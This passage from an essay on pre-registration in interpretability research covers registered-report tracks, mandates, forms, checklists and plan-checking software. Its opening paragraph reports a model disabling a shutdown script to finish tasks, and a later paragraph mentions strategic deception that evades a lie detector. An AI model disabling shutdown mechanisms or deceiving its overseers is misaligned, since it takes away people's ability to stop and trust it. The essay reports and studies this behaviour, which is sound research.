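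Some proxy tasks do not involve looking inside the model. Nanda's team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. This might have been a sign of self-preservation, but after reading the model's written reasoning, the team suspected that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

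Unlike pre-registration, such tests address the problem of measures that have little to do with the claim. The team considers a change in behaviour better evidence than a statement in interpretability's own terms, such as that a feature is "causally meaningful". It also doubts that most work on models as small as GPT-2 small will apply to advanced models. If that is right, making claims about small models more reliable has limited value, whichever method researchers use.

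The team says that in exploratory projects it is fine to pick the proxy task after finding the insight, so a researcher with a worthless insight could try several tasks until one succeeded by chance. Registering the task before running it would prevent this. In the shutdown study, for instance, registering the new prompt beforehand would have shown readers that the team had not tried many others first.

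A task can also be a poor proxy. The team's example is a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It would do well on a test full of such statements but fail when a model deceives strategically. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a test of usefulness can mislead without a suitable comparison. A steering experiment, for example, should check whether pushing the model's activity in a random direction changes its behaviour just as much.

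Success on a proxy task does not prove that the explanation is correct either. Nanda's team points out that steering worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 even though the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model. Such success may be enough for someone who wants a useful tool, but a claim about how the model works needs further tests.

### The lack of ground truth

Most machine-learning researchers can test their ideas on standard benchmarks. For example, they can count how many test pictures a new image classifier labels correctly, so a bad idea usually fails even if its inventors are careless with statistics. Mechanistic interpretability has no comparable score for whether an explanation is true. Critics often complain that its researchers have kept the relaxed habits of machine learning without the benchmarks that make those habits fairly safe.

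A registered prediction can come true even if the interpretation behind it is wrong. In a 2017 study, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of an old microprocessor, whose workings engineers fully understand, while it ran video games. Removing certain transistors stopped *Donkey Kong* but not the other games, which made them seem devoted to that game. They actually performed basic operations that the game needed. A researcher could still have registered the prediction that removing one of them again would stop only *Donkey Kong*, and it would have come true.

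Researchers can create ground truth by building networks whose workings they know. The hidden-goal experiment did this for a model's goal, and a benchmark called InterpBench does it for circuits, using small networks trained to follow a known algorithm. But a network forced to use a particular algorithm may not resemble the ones developers train normally, and researchers can't be sure which algorithms those learned.

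Without a reliable benchmark, researchers' own precautions matter more, which strengthens the case for registering tests. But researchers should check a method before they write a plan for using it on a language model. The plan is wasted effort if the method finds the same circuit in a random network, or misses a circuit that researchers built into a test network. Once a method has passed both checks, the main remaining risk is that researchers will choose among its settings after seeing the results, and a few hours spent on a plan can greatly reduce that risk.

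## Institutional changes that might raise uptake

Most researchers won't spend even a few hours on a plan that nobody asks for or rewards. Conferences, journals, funders and mentors could change that, and some have tried in other fields. The closest precedent is in software engineering, where conferences have accepted registered reports since 2020.

### A track shared by a conference and a journal

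The International Conference on Mining Software Repositories (MSR) opened the first registered reports track in software engineering. *Registered reports in software engineering* (Ernst and Baldassarre, 2023) describes how it works. Authors send the conference a five- or six-page plan. If reviewers accept it, the authors present it at the conference, and the journal *Empirical Software Engineering* promises to publish the finished study. The conferences ICSME and ESEM later joined the scheme.

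This arrangement would give interpretability researchers a venue for registered studies and more reward for null results. The conference provides an audience and a deadline, and a null result counts as a journal publication. Under the invented payoffs given earlier, that promise could make registration break even. The table shows what the software engineering tracks had produced by late 2022.

| Conference | Plans submitted | Plans accepted | Full papers submitted | Papers published |
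|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSR 2020 | 13 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| ICSME 2020 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| MSR 2021 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| ICSME 2021 | Unknown | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| ESEM 2021 | Unknown | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| MSR 2022 | 14 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| ESEM 2022 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Reviewers accepted 21 of 57 plans, or 37%, where both figures are known. Seven of the ten plans they accepted in 2020 had led to full papers by late 2022, and the journal had published five of these. The other three teams may have been slow or given up. The pandemic disrupted some studies, and Ernst and Baldassarre warn that their records may be incomplete. Their text mentions 16 papers still under review, while the table implies ten. Still, these figures are more informative than those from the NeurIPS workshops, whose organisers do not seem to have published the number of plans they accepted.

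Ernst and Baldassarre also surveyed authors and reviewers from the first track and received 25 responses. All participants said they would submit to such a track again. Eighteen were comfortable with an early acceptance leading to a journal paper, and six were not. One reviewer disliked having "this burden on my shoulders" at such an early stage. The survey could not reach people who had stayed away from the format, so it gives little evidence of how many others might use it.

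Editors do much of the extra work that registered reports require. They have to explain the format to new reviewers, move each study between the conference's and the journal's separate systems, and replace reviewers who leave between the two stages. MSR 2027's *Call for Registered Reports* assigns four reviewers to each plan and three to each finished paper. If reviewers accepted 37% of plans, a track would need about 27 submissions to produce ten studies, or 108 reviews of plans and 30 of papers. An interpretability workshop might struggle to find enough reviewers who understand ablation.

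It is also unclear how much work the first stage saves later. Ernst and Baldassarre write in one place that the journal's first decision has been to ask for minor revisions, but in another that finished papers have nearly always needed major ones. Authors had not flooded the tracks with half-formed plans to get free advice, though, and nobody had copied an accepted plan and published first, both of which had been early fears.

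Reviewing a plan takes one to three months. MSR 2027 set a deadline of 20 November 2026 and promises decisions on 4 February, nearly 11 weeks later. ICSME 2026's *Call for Registrations* allowed less than six weeks, from 11 May to 19 June. Either schedule would suit only the longer projects.

The tracks have had the most trouble with exploratory work. Ernst and Baldassarre found that reviewers struggled to judge plans for data-mining studies, which apply machine learning to software data, because researchers rarely predict which method will win. The conferences therefore introduced "continuity acceptance", in which reviewers approve a study's general approach without promising publication. At MSR 2027, authors who receive it get feedback and a chance to present, but must submit the finished paper to the journal as an ordinary article. ICSME 2026 and SANER 2025, another software engineering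 conference, promised publication only to confirmatory studies. Under that rule, a test of the 26-head circuit would qualify, but a proposal for a new kind of sparse autoencoder probably would not.

Even for confirmatory studies, the promise of publication has limits. MSR and ICSME welcome negative results but want more than "we tried and failed", such as an explanation of why the result was negative. SANER 2025 warned authors that publication was "not guaranteed by default". A team whose circuit misses its threshold for no obvious reason could follow its plan exactly and still fall short of the journal's requirements. ICSME 2026 also invited plans while its agreement with the journal was "currently being finalized". Organisers of an interpretability track would do better to secure the journal's commitment before inviting plans, and to make sure it covers null results that nobody can explain.

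Six years after the first track opened, registered reports still have low status in software engineering. MSR and ICSME do not publish accepted plans in their proceedings, and *Towards an OSF-based Registered Report Template for Software Engineering Controlled Experiments* (2026) lists limited acceptance by journals among the format's disadvantages.

Massacci and Mbaka (2026), in *On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"*, propose a more radical remedy for ICSE, the main software engineering conference. They would split an idea and its validation into separate papers. Authors would publish a registered proposal containing the idea and the method, and the following year anyone could submit a short report on carrying it out. Both would appear in the main track. Several teams could run the same plan, so replication would become part of ordinary publishing. Massacci and Mbaka expect that most ideas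 would fail when people other than their inventors tested them.

Having one team pre-register an experiment and another run it would suit some interpretability research, because an outside team can test a circuit in a public model in an afternoon. It would also separate the person who wants the mechanism to be real from the person who measures it. But the proposal is untested, and it depends on researchers wanting to run other people's experiments. They might if conferences counted a results report as a full publication, which would require reviewers to value a negative result as much as a new idea.

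### Requirements, badges and the case for a mandate

Requiring registration can raise uptake, as it did in medicine. In 2005, leading medical journals began refusing to publish unregistered clinical trials, and the number of trials on the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov rose from about 13,000 in May to nearly 23,000 in October. Registration is now also a legal requirement in the United States and Europe, as Cummins, Clarke and colleagues note in *RegCheck* (2026). According to Vaccaro, ClinicalTrials.gov holds over half a million entries.

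Psychologists have mostly relied on encouragement. Free services made registering easy, some journals award badges for open practices, and a growing number favour registered studies or offer registered reports. Vaccaro reports that the Open Science Framework hosts more than 100,000 public registrations, but that total covers many fields, and we can't tell from it what share of psychology studies are registered or how much badges contributed. Researchers who ignore badges lose only a small reward, whereas a medical team that ignored the journals' rule in 2005 risked losing its best chance of publication.

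Requiring pre-registration increases the number of registrations more reliably than it improves their quality. Cummins and colleagues cite undisclosed departures from registered plans, as well as studies from several fields in which researchers wrote plans too vague to depart from. Interpretability researchers who registered only because they had to might write "we will test whether the circuit explains the behaviour" without specifying a metric.

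Some researchers, including Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, want pre-registration to be mandatory in AI research. Vaccaro asks for somewhat less, and only for experiments that use AI agents as participants. She wants conferences and journals to encourage or require registration, or at a minimum to ask authors whether they registered and, if not, why. Researchers who hadn't registered would have to provide thorough robustness checks and present their results as exploratory or preliminary. She answers the worry that registration would stifle discovery by pointing out that researchers could still report unexpected findings if they labelled them as such.

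Riedel objected to a mandate because authors would take unregistered work to a competing journal. The medical editors avoided this problem by acting together. The three largest machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, could do the same, but they are under much less pressure to act. The medical editors were responding to the danger of hidden results about medicines, which is more pressing than a misleading claim about GPT-2 small.

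Critics also argue that registration is of little use unless nearly everyone does it. This is true of one benefit, which is that readers can find out about unpublished results. Suppose researchers run 100 circuit tests, of which 40 pass and 60 fail, and publish only the passes. If everyone had registered, a reader could find all 60 unpublished tests. If a random tenth had registered, the reader would find about six. Those who register are unlikely to be a random tenth, so those six could give a misleading picture of the rest.

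A reader can check whether a team chose its metric in advance by reading that team's registered plan, even if no other team registers. The objection therefore counts against using voluntary registration to measure publication bias, but not against asking individual teams to register their tests.

A narrower mandate could require pre-registration only for papers that claim to have confirmed a mechanism. It would exempt exploratory work and affect far fewer authors. Some would respond by weakening their claims, writing that a circuit "may" explain a behaviour, which would be an improvement if they had not tested the explanation properly. Editors would have to decide which papers claim confirmation, and authors would dispute those decisions.

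### Forms that fit the research

The surveys of psychologists described earlier found that many people who registered a study did not know what to include. A form written for interpretability research would help, and anyone could publish one.

In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) designed a pre-registration template for researchers who train models to predict outcomes. They illustrate the need for it with a study of how often people share a social media post. A model that predicts whether a post will be shared at least ten times can be close to 100% accurate, because few posts are shared that often. A model that predicts the number of shares from the same data explains only about 35% of the variation. Without pre-registration, a researcher could try both and publish only the first result.

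The form has two parts. Researchers complete the first before training any model. In it, they state the research question, the outcome, the information they will use to predict it, how they will divide and clean the data, how they will measure success and which simpler methods they will compare against. They complete the second after choosing a model but before running it on the test data. There they report how they trained the model, whether they have already looked at the test data, and what has changed since the first part.

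Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use the preregistration form in 90-minute sessions while building models to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Five saw benefits in the form. Several had to be reminded to commit to a choice instead of listing options. One came to prefer a different way of filling in missing answers but kept to the registered one because of the form. When asked what they would do if the model scored worse than expected on the test data, three described going back to that data in ways that would have made the final score unreliable unless they reported doing so.

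The study was small, had no comparison group, and did not measure whether people would use the form without being asked. It does suggest that a form should come with some teaching. Two of the students thought they should be able to keep updating the plan as they went, even after the researchers had explained its purpose.

The two-part design would suit interpretability well because it would reveal when a researcher had switched to a more flattering metric while exploring. In the first part, written before exploring, the researcher would name the behaviour, the model and the preferred metric, and set aside some prompts. Just before the final test, the researcher would complete the second part, naming the attention heads, the intervention and the threshold. If the metric had changed in between, readers would see both versions and the reason for the change. A project that began without a specific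 behaviour in mind could skip the first part.

Under Vaccaro's template, researchers who study several models list every model before they start and report the results for all of them. Results from three models named in advance are much better evidence than results from three picked from six after the results came in. Researchers also give the exact version of each model. The version matters little for GPT-2 small, but a company can change a model that researchers reach only through its servers, sometimes without changing the model's name.

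These forms take little effort. Hofman and colleagues suggest that saving each part to a code repository with a time stamp could be enough. They worry mainly that the researchers who choose to register may already be the careful ones, and that those who would benefit most may not register.

### A question on the submission checklist

A conference could ask all authors to mark each main analysis as planned or post hoc. Many authors already complete a checklist when they submit a paper, so adding a question would need no new system. The Association for Computational Linguistics, for example, published a completed checklist alongside the 2026 paper by Lan and colleagues.

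Two labels would probably be too few. An author who says an analysis was planned may have a dated record of it or only a memory, and memory is unreliable once the results are in. Three labels would separate these cases:

- planned, with a dated record that readers can open;
- planned, but not recorded;
- chosen after seeing some results.

Shalev Merin's full published list shows that such labelling is possible even for a study with about 70 analyses. For an ordinary paper with three main claims, it might take ten minutes.

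No machine-learning conference appears to have tried this, so it is unclear how authors would respond. They could mislabel an analysis without much risk. Reviewers might also mark down honest authors who choose the third label, which would encourage others to choose the second. Conferences could reduce that danger by telling reviewers that post hoc analyses are acceptable if the claims are modest. Hofman and colleagues observe that most existing machine-learning checklists are meant to improve reporting and do not necessarily change how researchers plan. This one might affect planning a little, because authors who expect the question have a reason to save a dated plan before their next study.

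The question would also help readers tell planned results from unplanned ones, so that they can discount the unplanned ones. In the payoff example, that discount could be enough to make registering worthwhile.

### Conditions set by funders and mentors

Funders can act before a study begins, when a plan is most useful. Vaccaro recommends that agencies consider requiring registration for grants that fund experiments on AI agents, as American health funders do for clinical trials. Applicants would describe what they intend to register and where. She also wants funders to pay for workshops and tutorials, since few machine-learning researchers have registered a study.

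Unlike journals, funders can also learn about studies that never become papers. They could ask for a final report listing the result of every registered test, and withhold the last payment until it arrives. This would reveal some of the unpublished null results. The requirement would not cover AI companies that fund their own research, or the independent researchers who wrote many of the 2026 papers and may have no grant.

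Mentorship programmes might also raise uptake, because they introduce many newcomers to the field. A programme could ask each participant to complete a short plan before the project's final test. A mentor who read the plan could catch the misunderstandings that Hofman and colleagues saw among their students, and participants might keep writing plans afterwards. There seems to be no published account of a programme trying this.

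Nanda sees junior researchers make the mistake of expecting a hypothesis too early, and a programme that required a full pre-registration plan in the first week would reinforce it. Mentors would also have to accept a failed prediction as a good outcome for a student, which is hard when the student needs a paper.

### A registry for AI safety experiments

Researchers can already use general registries, but in *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Aaron Scher considers building one for AI safety and linking it to a journal that would publish negative results. Researchers would submit their protocols in advance and ideally be guaranteed publication. Others could see what had failed and avoid repeating it. He adds that automated researchers might one day read thousands of such results and use them to forecast how AI systems will behave.

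Most of the post is about what could go wrong with a registry. Some safety research is private, so the registry would never be complete. Some could be dangerous to publish, for instance if it helped people misuse a model. Leaving out dangerous work might create obvious gaps that point newcomers towards it, though Scher thinks this argument is too broad, because it would count against any clear overview of the field. A researcher who registered a plan and then found something dangerous would spread the finding by publishing it, but staying silent might reveal that there was something to hide.

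Scher also worries about the quality of the entries. Like Nanda, he thinks a failure means little if readers doubt the researcher's competence. Someone would therefore have to review the entries, and the best reviewers may have more valuable work to do. The registry would also need wide support from researchers, who would have to spend time writing up failures for a venue their colleagues might not respect. Scher concludes that the registry "doesn't seem like a very good idea", given the work involved and the chance that it would fail.

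His doubts about a new institution seem right, but several of the difficulties are smaller for interpretability. Testing how GPT-2 small chooses between two names is not dangerous, and a company can publish a hash of a plan that it needs to keep secret. Researchers could also register on the Open Science Framework instead of building a new registry, and agree on a keyword so that others can find their plans. That would provide the time stamp and the search function without the journal, the reviewers or the guarantee.

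Scher suggests two cheaper measures. Well-known researchers could publicly encourage others to publish negative results, and funders could offer small grants for writing them up. Neither measure requires registration, but the grants would directly reward researchers for reporting null results. A funder could restrict the grants to registered studies, so that only researchers who had committed to a plan would receive them.

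### Software that compares the plan with the paper

All these changes work better if somebody reads the plans, but reviewers seldom do. Cummins and colleagues cite a survey of reviewers for medical journals in which only 34.3% had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years. They also cite a study of articles in the *PLOS* journals suggesting that very few editors and reviewers there consult registrations.

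RegCheck automates part of the work of comparing a paper with its preregistered plan. A user supplies both documents and chooses what to compare, such as the sample size or the main outcome. The software finds the most relevant passages in each, and a language model classifies the paper as departing from the plan, matching it or giving too little evidence to tell. Each result links to the exact quotations so the user can check it. In an invented example of a diabetes trial, RegCheck flags two departures. The researchers registered a change in blood sugar as the main outcome but reported the share of patients whose blood sugar fell below a certain level. They also excluded patients with a kidney function score below 45, when the plan had said 30.

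Cummins and colleagues think an ordinary chatbot's comparison of the documents would vary too much with the wording of the request. They cite a study in which small formatting changes, such as whether a colon was present, shifted a model's accuracy on a classification task by up to 76 percentage points. RegCheck uses fixed instructions and judges each item separately, so a mistake about the hypotheses does not affect its judgment of the analysis. It is free online, and researchers can also run it on their own computers, which matters for reviewers who are not allowed to upload a confidential manuscript.

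RegCheck's accuracy is still uncertain. Informally, the team thinks it is generally very accurate and catches departures from the preregistration that people miss, but the formal evaluation was still under way in July 2026. The team wants RegCheck to agree with human readers as often as they agree with one another. That may be a modest standard, since people often disagree about what counts as a departure.

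RegCheck has ready-made lists for psychology, medicine, economics and animal research, but none for machine learning. Users can write their own lists, but interpretability papers often leave details of the method in the code. The team is developing an extension that compares planned analyses with code, so it could be more useful here than the current version.

The tool cannot detect whether a researcher ran the experiment before writing the plan, and it has nothing to compare if the plan is vague or missing. It is therefore unlikely to persuade many people to register. It might even deter some, because it makes departures from their plans easier to find. It would mainly help by making other incentives fairer. A conference that gave credit for registration could quickly check whether authors had earned it, and authors could run the same check before submitting and disclose what they had changed.

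### Review that continues after publication

At the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Lan and colleagues proposed an online platform for following up on papers after publication. Researchers could post replications, criticisms, partial results and failed attempts at any time, and the community would gradually turn the lessons into guidelines for checking interpretability studies.

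Their main example is the dispute described earlier between two teams over how small networks learn a mathematical operation. Pre-registration would probably not have prevented it. Each team could have registered its own method, followed it faithfully and still reached the conclusion it did. A shared place to compare the experiments might have revealed the difference in methods sooner.

In a second example, a researcher commenting under a 2022 forum post reported testing the 26-head circuit with a different method, causal scrubbing, and recovering only a fraction of the original logit difference, but was unsure how to interpret the numbers. People who read only the conference paper would not have known about this check. Lan and colleagues argue that much of what the field knows about its own results is scattered across forums, chat servers and social media, where newcomers cannot easily find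 it and where it may disappear.

A platform for reviews and replications would give people credit for this work by letting them build a public record of it, much as programmers do with their code, and show it to employers. An automated system would trace which claims depend on which evidence and warn readers when a result that others rely on turns out to be wrong. It could also record whether researchers had fixed a hypothesis in advance, so that registering a plan would have a visible use.

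All of this depends on people taking part, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet attracted users. The researchers best qualified to check a result have the least time, and a portfolio of reviews helps a career only if employers look at it. Moderators would also have to deal with spam and disputes about who counts as an expert. Second Look Research, a smaller effort, already produces open replications of interpretability and AI safety studies. This work requires a paid or committed team but not a whole community.

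### Which changes to try first

The table ranks the eight changes by how important an obstacle each would remove and how well it has worked elsewhere.

| Rank | Change | Obstacle it addresses | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Registered-report track shared with a journal | Null results earn little, and there is nowhere to submit a plan | 31 accepted plans and six published papers in software engineering by late 2022 |
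| 2 | Joint requirement for papers that claim to confirm a mechanism | Authors lose nothing by not registering | Very strong in medicine, untried in machine learning |
| 3 | Short two-part form | Researchers don't know what to write | A trial with six students |
| 4 | Checklist question | Readers can't tell planned analyses from post hoc ones | None found |
| 5 | Condition of a grant or mentorship place | Nobody asks for a plan | Used for clinical trials, no record found for mentorship |
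| 6 | Automatic comparison of plan and paper | Nobody checks the plan | A working tool without a completed evaluation |
| 7 | Continuous collaborative review | Checking other people's work earns little credit | A proposal without users |
| 8 | Separate registry for AI safety | Failed experiments stay hidden | A proposal that its author doubted |

The order of the first two changes is a judgement. Medicine's requirement has by far the better record, but it comes second because trial registration protected patients, much of interpretability research has nothing to register, and no group of AI editors has shown any sign of acting together. A single workshop and a journal with willing editors could start a track next year. However, the track's record is small and comes from a field whose researchers were already debating their statistical methods.

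Ranks three to five are closer to guesses, because none of these changes has a track record in machine learning by which to compare them. Someone who cared most about ease of adoption would put the checklist question first, because a conference could add it in a day and learn from the answers how many authors claim to have planned their analyses. The answers would also give the first rough estimate of how often interpretability researchers register their work. The last two ranks are less doubtful, because both changes need many people to join before they help anyone.

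Some of these changes would work better together. A form would mostly attract people who already register unless it came with a reward, and requiring plans without providing a form would produce vague ones. A workshop could test a modest combination by publishing a two-part form, adding the checklist question and reserving a few places for studies it accepts before the results exist. If the organisers recorded how many plans they received, how many they accepted and how many were completed, later organisers would have more information than the NeurIPS organisers left.
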